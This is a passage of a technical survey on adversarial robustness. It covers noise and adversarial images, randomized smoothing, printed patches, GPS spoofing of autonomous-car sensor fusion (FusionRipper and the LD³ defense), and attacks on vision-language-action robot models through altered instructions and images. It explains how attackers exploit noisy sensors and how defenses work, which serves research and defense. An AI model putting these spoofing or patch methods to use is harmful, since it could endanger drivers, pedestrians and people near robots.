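Ford and colleagues tested classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs of 1,000 kinds). For each test image, they measured the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used a white-box attack to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. The attack may have missed closer errors, so the true distances could be shorter.

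The method can also make an image look far safer than it is if it counts only one kind of error, as one photograph of a panda shows. With noise of $\sigma=0.08$, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle." If the boundary for that error is flat, this rate puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri," a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the indri boundary were also flat, noise would cause that error in about 38% of copies.

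A second result, which follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for error regions of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate $p$ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the defender. The result applies to the noisy images rather than the clean original, which suits cameras because their images always contain some noise. However, it assumes Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and the processing inside a camera breaks that assumption.

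### Training on noise

When Ford and colleagues trained networks on images with Gaussian noise, the networks tolerated more noise and their nearest errors moved further away. Adversarial training also had both effects, but it improved noise tolerance less and the distance to the nearest error more. A robust network's remaining errors can look reasonable. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) describes an image of a ship that fooled a robust CIFAR-10 network only after a change of length 1.12, when a person might also mistake it for a car at first glance.

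Networks trained with noise still made many errors on noisy images. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images, but only 77.5% of new images with the same level of noise.

The benefit also depended heavily on the form of the noise. On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five noise strengths. On JPEG versions of the noisy images, it raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest strength, the noise-trained network scored 57% without compression and 10% with it, although a person can hardly see the difference. JPEG compression correlates errors between pixels, as other camera processing does. Training on independent noise may therefore protect an agent from its own camera's noise much less than a test in software would suggest.

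### A guarantee from a noisy vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn accuracy under noise into a guarantee. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change to the image shorter than

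$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result of the vote.

The proof starts from the fact that an attack $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of $\delta$. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies squarely across the direction of the shift. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one then falls from $p_A$ to

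$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $p_A=99\%$, that limit is 0.23, the same number as before. Ford and colleagues' formula estimates how far away the original classifier's nearest error is, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the vote has no error closer than that.

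In practice, the guaranteed distances are short. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of images against changes of length up to 0.5, but for only 12% against changes up to 3.0. The longer guarantee needed more noise, which reduced accuracy without an attack from 67% to 44%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, raised the guaranteed shares to 74% and 29% on a sample of 100 images. They removed most of the added noise before classification with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and trained the classifier on the cases where this removal was least accurate.

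A change of length 1.0 can alter 1,000 pixels by 8 color levels each. Changing every color value in a 50-by-50-pixel patch by 100 levels has a length of about 34, far outside these guarantees. Patches need a different kind of smoothing, in which the classifier processes only a small part of the image at a time. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) notes that its guarantees rest on assumptions about the patch's size and placement that don't always hold.

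Smoothing is also slow. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies to certify each image, so certifying every picture from a car camera that takes 12 a second would require 120,000 network runs per second. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of these runs with a single run of a second network that estimates the guaranteed distance.

An agent can also average over a few noisy copies of its input without seeking a guarantee. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests this on networks that predict where another car will go. In the attack, the other driver deviates from a normal path by up to 0.25 meters to mislead the prediction. On data from German roundabouts, the attack raised the average error of a predictor called Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 meters. The table shows the effect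 of averaging 20 predictions.

| Noise added for averaging | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 4.99 m |
| Positions, 0.25 m | 0.34 m | 1.41 m |
| Control inputs, 0.25 m, also used in training | 0.38 m | 0.49 m |
| Control inputs, 1 m, not used in training | 0.79 m | 10.60 m |

Noise in control inputs, such as acceleration, still produces a path that a car could drive. The best version removed most of the damage but tripled the error in normal traffic, and the worst more than doubled the error under attack. With a second predictor, ADAPT, noise in positions worsened the roundabout predictions with and without an attack, while mild noise in the control inputs slightly improved them. Averaging therefore helps only if the network already handles that kind of noise well.

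### Adding noise to a finished attack

In randomized smoothing, the defender chooses the noise, adds it to many copies of the input, and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. A camera adds its own noise only once per frame, and that noise can either make an attack fail or help it succeed.

If an attacker moves an image just past a flat boundary, new noise brings it back about half the time. An image at a distance $m$ past the boundary stays misclassified with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, so an attack that moves it $2.33\sigma$ past the boundary succeeds 99% of the time. In the earlier example, with noise of $\sigma=0.1$, the attacker would have to enlarge the change from 0.23 to 0.47, which is still only 1/83 the length of the noise.

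Noise helps an attacker whose change to an image is too small to cause an error by itself. Moving a clean image 0.15 toward a decision boundary 0.23 away doesn't change how it is classified. With the same noise, that change raises the error rate from 1% to about 20%, or more than two wrong frames a second for a camera that takes 12 frames a second.

Other researchers expect noise to protect much better than this. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) argues that adversarial inputs occupy small, rare regions, so unpredictable noise will probably move an attacked image out of them. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) conjectures that Gaussian noise greatly weakens attacks on models that take images and text. The disagreement is about the shape of the error region, because noise easily moves an image out of a small region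 but not out of one that extends far beyond a flat boundary.

The most direct tests, which compare the same attack with and without added noise, come from audio. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes an attack that keeps speech models talking. The attack still worked under weak noise but gradually failed as the noise became about as large as the attack itself. This result fits the small-pocket view better, because noise of that size would hardly matter at a flat boundary, where so little of it points in the harmful direction. One possible reason is that the attacker needed a particular unusual output, not just any mistake.

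*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that Gaussian noise gave reasonable protection only when it was strong enough to harm the model's normal performance. The attacker in that test also didn't know about the noise. An attacker who knew about it could search for a change to the input that works under many samples of the noise.

### Printed patches and real cameras

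*AdvScene* (2026) points out that a patch has to survive printing, camera capture and sensor noise, as well as changes in distance, angle and light. Attackers commonly prepare for this by optimizing over many simulated variations, as Cao and colleagues did with their traffic cone.

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much weaker an attack can become when it is printed. They made patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, and tested them against two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digitally inserted patch and 0.90 with a printed one, so the printed patches reduced confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital ones.

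Biton and colleagues attribute the patches' loss of effectiveness to color errors in printing and noise in the camera. Printing changed more than 99% of the patches' pixels. Even in a controlled laboratory, 78% of pixels changed on average between two photographs of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart. But the researchers didn't test the two causes separately, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from noise. The detector did miss a real cup when they optimized a pattern while projecting it onto the cup and filming the result, a process that took the camera's errors into account.

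Distance weakens a patch because the camera averages away its fine detail. At twice the distance, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes this loss of detail as unavoidable when the viewing distance and angle vary. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers filmed a printed patch with a phone, and the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 meters. A patch would therefore affect a car's detector most at close range, when the car has the least time to brake.

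In the same experiment, the patch worked less well in brighter light. If grain were the main thing weakening the patch, it should have worked better there, where images are less grainy. The result is consistent with noise pushing images toward an error, but brighter light may also have changed the patch's colors or made the object easier to detect.

An attack's success can also depend on the camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reported attacks tuned to one camera's optics or image processing that succeeded more than 90% of the time but did not affect other cameras with the same classifier. An attacker who doesn't know the camera could therefore fail. Wei and colleagues largely overcame this limitation in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* (2024) by training a patch against a network that imitated camera processing and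 kept adjusting its settings to weaken the patch. The finished patch hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four smartphones.

Drones are harder to attack with adversarial patches. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that a patch seen from the air has to work over longer distances and larger changes in apparent size. Overall, camera noise and processing protect well against attackers who ignore them, but much less against those who account for them when optimizing the attack.

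### Near-perfect accuracy in noise, none under attack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared robustness to random noise and to attacks across 229 trained classifiers. The table shows accuracy for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. The last column uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

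| Training | Clean images | Noise up to 0.03 per value | Noise up to 0.12 per value | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The distance formula explains how a network can be 99% accurate under noise and 0% accurate under attack. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Even if this noise caused only one error in a billion tries, a flat decision boundary would be only 0.10 from the input. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 input values by up to 0.03 can make a change of length 1.66. No practical noise test could measure an error rate low enough to rule out such an attack.

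Adversarial training also gave the best results in noise, but it lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training against noise. A mathematical result in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) is consistent with adversarial training losing more clean accuracy than noise training does. In a simple linear model, the accuracy lost by withstanding nearly all random changes approaches zero as the number of coordinates grows, while the accuracy lost by withstanding every possible change does not.

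A noise test is therefore better at exposing a bad defense than at confirming a good one. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They also found an exception, in which adversarial training made a network for handwritten digits more resistant to small attacks but no more accurate in noise.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also gives evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. As the researchers forced a network to pass its information through a narrower layer, its accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while its accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. This evidence is limited because accuracy under attack was already low and had little room to fall.

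The link is least reliable for weather. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that noise added inside a network, modeled on its reactions to Gaussian noise, protected against attacks about as well as noise modeled on the attacks. Robustness to one kind of more natural image change mostly didn't carry over to another. In Ford and colleagues' tests, noise training lowered ImageNet accuracy in simulated fog from 60% to 54%. Adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog also reduces contrast, so training that makes a car's camera network harder to attack could make it less accurate in fog.

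## GPS spoofing that succeeds when other sensors are noisy

In the previous section, the camera noise and the attack affected the same image. When a car estimates its position from several sensors, noise in one sensor can also strengthen an attack on another. The car relies less on the noisy sensor and more on the others, and an attacker may control one of those.

In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals that overpower the real ones, so the receiver calculates a false position. Civilian GPS lacks the authentication that would expose the fake signals. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) cites an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships in Russia since 2016.

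### How noise shifts the weight to GPS

Suppose that a car measures its sideways position in two ways, with GPS and by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives each reading a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. GPS's share is then

$$w_G=\frac{1/\sigma_G^2}{1/\sigma_G^2+1/\sigma_L^2}=\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_L^2},$$

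where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_L$ are the typical errors of GPS and LiDAR. This is inverse-variance weighting, the same rule that set the camera's share in the simulated-snow example.

With a LiDAR error of 0.1 meters and a GPS error of 0.3 meters, GPS gets 10% of the weight, so a spoofed GPS shift of 1 meter moves the position estimate by 0.1 meters. If the LiDAR error rises to 0.6 meters, GPS gets 80% of the weight, and the same shift moves the estimate by 0.8 meters. The new weights would be correct without spoofing, because GPS would then be the more accurate sensor.

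Noisier LiDAR also weakens a check that GPS and LiDAR agree. Without spoofing, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_L^2}$, so when the LiDAR error rises to 0.6 meters, a check that allows three standard deviations must widen its tolerance from 0.95 meters to 2.0 meters. A 1-meter false shift would trigger the tighter check in about 56% of readings but the looser one in only 7%. Engineers can't simply keep the tighter tolerance, because ordinary noise would then trigger the check in about 16% of readings.

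The two effects multiply, so a sixfold increase in LiDAR error gives the attacker 17 times as much influence. A false shift as large as the tolerance moves the estimate by just under 0.1 meters when LiDAR is good and by 1.6 meters when it is poor.

A Kalman filter repeats this weighting over time. It predicts the car's position from the last estimate and the car's motion, then moves the prediction $x$ toward each new reading $z$:

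$$\hat x=x+K(z-x),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}.$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance of the reading. Before using a reading, the filter usually calculates $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ and rejects the reading if the result is too high. The object tracker that Hallyburton and colleagues attacked uses a similar check. When the filter is uncertain, $P$ is large, so the filter accepts readings further from its prediction and moves its estimate further toward them.

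This test compares a reading with the filter's own prediction, so if false GPS readings move the estimate far enough, the accurate LiDAR readings look like outliers and the filter rejects them.

### FusionRipper

Shen, Won and colleagues studied the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines GPS, LiDAR and an inertial unit and had a reported accuracy of about 5 centimeters. They searched for the most damaging false GPS positions an attacker could send over ten seconds. None of the attacks they tried moved the position estimate by more than 0.076 meters in noise-free synthetic data where the car drove straight at a constant speed. GPS readings arrived once a second, and the five LiDAR readings between one GPS reading and the next pulled the estimate back.

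In a four-minute recording from a real car, the worst attack caused a position error of more than 0.076 meters in 90% of the ten-second windows and more than 2 meters in 14%. In that 14%, the error grew exponentially and the filter eventually rejected LiDAR, which the researchers call the take-over effect.

Takeovers tended to happen when the filter was already uncertain (a correlation of 0.42) or when the LiDAR software reported high uncertainty (0.44). They correlated only weakly (0.12) with the distance between the LiDAR position and the filter's normal estimate. An attacker therefore benefits mainly from the errors the software expects, which determine the weights and may differ from the errors it actually makes.

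The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty but can infer it from the car's movement. In the FusionRipper attack, a following vehicle first sends false GPS signals that shift the car's measured position by a small, constant amount. If the car then drifts noticeably within its lane, GPS evidently has a lot of influence on the position estimate, and the attacker makes the shift grow quickly. The car moves in the opposite direction to the false shift because it steers to correct an error that doesn't exist.

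The researchers aimed to send the car either off the road, which takes a deviation of about 0.9 meters on a local street, or into the oncoming lane, which takes about 2.4 meters. The table shows success rates on recorded drives.

| Attack | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each recording, lowest of six | 97% | 91.3% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen on other recordings, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
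| Random false positions, one recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The best-known figures, 97% and 91.3%, are for an attacker who can follow the car for two minutes and has the best settings for that drive. The figures in the second row better indicate what an attacker could achieve on a new road.

### What the recordings leave open

Shen, Won and colleagues inserted the false positions into recorded data rather than broadcasting a signal to a real car, citing cost and legal restrictions. Recorded data doesn't change in response to steering, but when they calculated how steering would have changed one recording, the success rates barely fell, to 97.0% and 93.9%. In a driving simulator, the car hit a barrier or a stop sign, but the simulated LiDAR had only independent Gaussian noise.

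Five of the six recordings lacked the map needed for LiDAR positioning. For those, the researchers assumed a LiDAR system that always gave the true position, with a constant reported uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder, which is reasonable, but it also means LiDAR noise can't have caused the takeovers in those recordings. The vulnerability must have come from something else, such as GPS noise before the attack, inertial errors or the car's motion. The attacks also lasted much longer than the ten seconds allowed in the noise-free test.

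Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one the researchers could test. FusionRipper also defeated two simpler filters every time, but those had errors of more than a meter without an attack, and even random false positions usually shifted their estimates far enough for the car to leave the road. It was unclear whether other companies' cars were vulnerable. Synced (2021) reported that the researchers had contacted 29 companies, of which 17 were investigating and one was working on a fix.

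### Acceleration, bridges and drones

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ghost Navigator* that a car's motion can increase the influence of GPS even when no sensor becomes noisier. In their noise-free simulations, the filter gave GPS more weight as the car accelerated. They then timed attacks on Apollo's filter to periods of acceleration or steady cruising. Attacks meant to send the car off the road succeeded 82% of the time, and those meant to send it into the oncoming lane succeeded 73.5%, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. The comparison favors the new attack because it started only within selected stretches of the route, while FusionRipper started anywhere.

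In one test, a false GPS shift moved the estimate about 17% further than expected at every acceleration when the filter did not take the car's velocity as an input. With velocity included, the excess was smaller when the car drove steadily but almost as large at the strongest acceleration, so the extra input seems to have helped least when the car was most exposed to spoofing.

They also made a real vehicle hit a curb. The vehicle was moving at no more than 4 meters per second, and they inserted the false positions into its software instead of broadcasting fake GPS signals.

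Drones have a similar weakness. *SSD* (2025) reports that maneuvers raise the weight a drone's filter gives to GPS, so the same false signal does more damage. The filter may give GPS most of the weight even before a maneuver. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates a drone with typical position errors of 0.9 meters for LiDAR and 0.6 meters for GPS. If those were its only sensors, inverse-variance weighting would give GPS 69% of the weight.

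Some places make LiDAR positioning unreliable every time, although Shen, Won and colleagues treated vulnerable periods as unpredictable. *GLIO2* (2026), a study of a new positioning system, includes a drive across a bridge with a main span of 2,160 meters. The long, straight deck gave LiDAR few features for measuring progress along the road, while GPS reception was excellent. A spoofer there might find it easier to falsify how far the car has traveled than to push it sideways. On a drone flying low over a plain, LiDAR can measure only height from the flat ground, so the drone depends on other sensors for its horizontal position.

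An attacker may be able to cause a LiDAR failure instead of waiting for one. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes false laser signals that disrupted LiDAR positioning even in a place with many distinctive features, where earlier attacks had no effect. Its proposed defense, which uses a robot's standard sensors, detected the resulting errors with more than 90% accuracy.

### Checking the position against lane markings

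A camera can measure how far a car is from its lane markings without using GPS. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, built a defense called LD³ on this comparison. It adds up disagreements over time:

$$S_i=\max\big(0,\ S_{i-1}+|D_i^{\text{fused}}-D_i^{\text{lane}}|-b\big).$$

The two $D$ terms are estimates of the car's distance from the lane center, one from the fused position and one from the camera, and $b$ is an allowance for normal disagreement between them. The researchers set $b$ at 0.6 meters and the alarm threshold at 0.1. A steady disagreement of 0.65 meters adds 0.05 at each reading and sets off the alarm on the third reading, while a steady disagreement of 0.55 meters never sets it off.

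LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on recorded drives, with no false alarms. The researchers chose its settings using the same recordings, so it could perform worse on a new road. They also had to calculate what the camera would have measured during an attack, because the recorded car had stayed in its lane.

After detecting an attack, the car still has to steer safely while it stops. On one highway, more than 75% of attacks still succeeded after detection if the car braked but kept steering by the false position. LD³ instead combines the fused position with one from the camera, giving less weight to whichever puts the car farther from the lane center. With LD³, every car in the recorded tests stopped within its lane.

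Shen, Luo and colleagues then considered an ideal attacker who knows exactly how the defense works. The camera limits how far this attacker can move the car without raising an alarm, but lane-detection errors raise that limit. The limit is 0.7 meters with no errors, 0.99 meters with an average error, and 1.29 meters with a rare large error. The researchers point out that even 1.29 meters falls short of their 1.3-meter attack goal and would require unrealistic knowledge and control. But in the 2020 study, 0.9 meters was enough to send a car off a narrow local road.

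The defense also worked in a parking-lot test on a full-size vehicle, though the lane position came from a map instead of a camera. The defense doesn't work where there are no lane markings, but only 0.8% of the recorded attacks reached their goal in such places. It also can't detect whether the car is on the right road, since it measures only the position within a lane.

### Other references for position

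A detector can also compare the movement implied by GPS with the movement that onboard sensors measure. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea, designed for drones and small robots, and found it only slightly better than guessing for cars. On a winding route, its motion model's average error exceeded a meter within one second. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, instead trained a network to track how the difference between the two measurements changes over time. It detected both attacks in one dataset within four readings, but two attacks are very little evidence.

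An attacker can also design a false route that passes such a comparison. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false route can match both the car's real movements and the road network. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a similar problem for groups of drones that check their positions against one another. If a spoofer shifts every drone by the same amount, the distances between them don't change. Giving some drones a trusted, independent position reference reduced the error of the others from about 10.1 to 0.39 meters.

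*FAST-LIVGO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) normally uses LiDAR, camera and inertial data to reject bad GPS readings, but switches to GPS-aided recovery when LiDAR and vision degrade. This is sensible when sensors fail by accident, but it makes the system rely on GPS in the conditions that most help a spoofer.

*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) presents a robot for smoky or dusty tunnels without GPS. The robot switches to radar and inertial sensors when LiDAR becomes unreliable. A car with this fallback might not need to give GPS so much weight, although radar positioning would have to be accurate enough to keep it in its lane.

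### Does learned fusion inherit the weakness?

A neural network that learns to give more weight to the sensor with lower uncertainty has the same basic weakness as a Kalman filter. If noise raises LiDAR's uncertainty, a false GPS signal gains influence unless something else leads the network to discount it. Shen, Luo and colleagues warn that an attacker can control the uncertainty a sensor reports, so LD³ also checks how far each source would move the car.

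Learned confidence can also be wrong without an attack. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested networks that combine text with tabular data. When the text failed on a Reddit task, weighting the inputs by confidence gave an error rate of 45.0%, the same as simple fusion, because confidence in the failed input stayed high. Weighting by a separate estimate of each input's competence reduced the error to 30.9%, but on a second dataset it made no difference when the text failed.

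In *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), a network that combined images and sound often identified the image as the corrupted input when the sound was corrupted. Weights that varied by example identified the corrupted input more accurately. These tasks are very different from driving, but they show that a network can learn to weight its inputs without learning which one is unreliable.

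Better uncertainty estimates help with natural noise. *Environment-Aware Learning of Smooth GNSS Covariance Dynamics for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trained a model to predict GPS error on a racing car and avoided the overconfident estimates that caused errors in its position filter. Better estimates may not help against spoofing, because a false signal can appear no noisier than a real one. In the FusionRipper tests, the false readings had the same uncertainty as the median normal GPS reading. Attackers can also target the uncertainty estimates. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes attacks that make a network overconfident from attacks that make it underconfident. An underconfidence attack on an accurate sensor could cause the system to give more weight to a false one.

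One remedy is to estimate trust separately from confidence. *GLST* (2026) does this for cars that share what their sensors detect. It adjusts the network's original weights with trust scores, so a car that sends confident but suspicious data gradually loses influence. It does not exclude the car, because an unreliable source may still provide some useful observations.

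## Robot arms that combine images, instructions and joint readings

Many robot arms now run on neural networks that learn from examples how much to rely on each input, whereas the position filters in the previous section weight their sensors by a written rule. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate," and outputs the arm's movements. Many VLAs also take in readings from the robot's body, such as joint angles and gripper position.

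*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes such a model as

$$\hat a_{t:t+H-1}=\pi_\theta\big(o_t,\ \ell,\ s_{t-K+1},\ldots,s_t\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the set of camera images at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction and the $s$ terms are the last $K$ body readings. The output is a short sequence of $H$ movements. According to Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, the widely used model pi-zero takes in several images, the instruction and body readings, while the older OpenVLA sees the scene only through a fixed camera.

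### How one bad movement leads to others

Vision-language-action models learn mostly by imitation. An operator steers the arm through a task many times, and training adjusts the model to reproduce the operator's movements. Most of the recorded attempts succeed, so the recordings contain few examples of a gripper that has closed beside a bowl or knocked it over. If a small error puts the arm in such a position, the model receives images and joint readings unlike most of its training data. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can take the arm further from familiar positions.

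Suppose that a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while the scene is familiar, and that after the first mistake every later step is wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, compared with $\varepsilon T$ if the model could recover at once. With an error rate of 0.1% and 200 steps, the model gets nearly 20 steps wrong instead of 0.2. This is the worst case; in practice, a camera often lets the arm correct a small miss. Tests on recorded data can be misleading because they leave out this effect. A robot's mistake changes what its sensors measure next, whereas the next frame of a recording is the same even if an object detector misses a car.

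### Seventeen ways to disturb a robot arm

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 17 perturbations. Six altered the images, three reworded the instruction, three changed the environment and five altered the movement commands. The table shows average success rates for pi-zero alone, pi-zero with an existing visual defense called BYOVLA, and pi-zero trained with the researchers' own method, RobustVLA.

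| Perturbation | Pi-zero | With BYOVLA | With RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Images | 62.6% | 66.6% | 90.0% |
| Instructions | 80.9% | 81.8% | 88.5% |
| Environment | 74.8% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| Movement commands | 44.5% | 43.6% | 53.3% |

BYOVLA finds the image regions that most affect the model and uses other AI models to edit out irrelevant details. It improved success by an average of 4.0 points when the images were corrupted, but gave no average improvement across the other perturbations. Among the image corruptions, it helped greatly with dead pixels but lowered success when colors changed or the picture shifted.

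In a separate test, noise added to pi-zero's movements reduced its success rate to 52.4% when the noise equaled 2.5% of the range of possible movements, and the model failed completely at 5%. Movements are outputs, so these results don't measure how well the model copes with a noisy sensor, but they do show what can happen once any error has moved the arm off course.

The pattern of the error mattered as well as its size. On a scale where commands run from -1 to 1, pi-zero succeeded 63.5% of the time with random errors of up to 0.04, but 23.0% of the time with a constant offset of 0.03, the kind of error a badly calibrated joint produces. Random errors partly cancel, so over 100 steps without correction they would typically add up to about 0.23, while the constant offset would add up to 3.

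Guo and colleagues conclude that movement is the most fragile part of a VLA, but *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that faulty movement commands did the least damage on average. The benchmark tested seven newer models with 22 perturbations at three strengths. The models kept an average of 60.8% of their normal success with faulty movement commands, 56.4% with faulty instructions, 55.4% with faulty images and 54.0% with faulty body readings. Pi-zero's successor, pi-0.5, still succeeded 68.5% of the time with random movement errors whose standard deviation was 0.1. The two studies used different models and may have scaled the noise differently. As in comparisons of camera and LiDAR attacks, the ranking also depends on how strong the researchers made each perturbation.

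In LIBERO-MOR, something besides the perturbations may also have differed between the normal and perturbed runs. At its mildest setting, every perturbation, including image compression that a person would hardly notice, lowered pi-0.5's success rate by at least 21 points. The success rate was also lower with one irrelevant object on the table (75.5%) than with five (93.0%). It is therefore safer to compare the perturbations with one another than with the normal score.

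### Training against the most harmful corruption

Pi-zero produces a movement by starting from random numbers and changing them step by step. During training, it learns which direction to change them in, and the loss $L(o,A)$ measures how far its predicted direction is from the one that leads to the demonstrated movement $A$, given the inputs $o$. RobustVLA minimizes

$$L(o,A)+\lambda_{\text{in}}\max_{\omega}L(\omega(o),A)+\lambda_{\text{out}}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(o,A+\delta).$$

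The term with $\omega$ corrupts the inputs but leaves the correct movement unchanged, because a grainy picture of a bowl doesn't change where the bowl is. The term with $\delta$ shifts the demonstrated movement slightly, in whichever way raises the loss most, so that the model learns a range of nearby movements instead of a single one. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

To choose which corruption to train on at step $n$, the method picks the one with the highest value of

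$$r_n(\omega)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{N_n(\omega)}}.$$

Here $r_n$ is the extra loss the corruption causes and $N_n$ is how often the method has used it. The square root favors corruptions the method has rarely tried, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Without this selection rule, average success across the 17 perturbations fell from 76.6% to 69.3%.

The full method's 76.6% success rate was 12.6 points above BYOVLA's and 14.0 above that of pi-zero alone. Most of the gain came from corrupted images, and the training corruptions appear to have been largely the same kinds as those in the test. Training did not include external pushes on the arm, so they better show how far the benefit extends. Under those pushes, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The gain against movement errors was also modest, probably because training used only recorded demonstrations. The model practiced slightly altered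 movements but never saw the unfamiliar scenes they would lead to.

Guo and colleagues then trained a real arm on four tasks, with 25 demonstrations each. They changed the lighting, added irrelevant objects, corrupted the images with software, disturbed the motors' calibration and communication, and passed spoken instructions through speech recognition. Every method succeeded every time without these disturbances, but with them RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. More data closed part of the gap. On one task, going from 25 to 100 demonstrations raised pi-zero's success rate from 37.5% to 65.0% and RobustVLA's from 92.5% to 95.0%.

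Disturbances can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. If one disturbance cuts a robot's success rate to 80% of normal and another cuts it to 70%, the two together should cut it to 56% if their effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, and consistently found lower success than this rule predicts. RobustVLA also beat pi-zero by 14.5 points when Guo and colleagues combined an input error with an output error.

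### Attacks on the image, the instruction or both

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, attacked a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO. Some attacks altered only the instruction and some only the image. A third kind altered both, to disrupt the match between words and the parts of the picture they refer to. This joint attack maximized

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j')\big|,$$

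where $p_i$ and $w_j$ are the model's internal representations of image region $i$ and word $j$, $p_i'$ and $w_j'$ are the same representations after the attack, and the cosine measures how similar a region and a word are.

| Attack | Input changed | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Words optimized to change the movement | Instruction | 79% |
| Vague references, such as "the object" | Instruction | 74% |
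| Gaussian noise | Image | 48% |
| Optimized patch on an object in the scene | Image | 75% |
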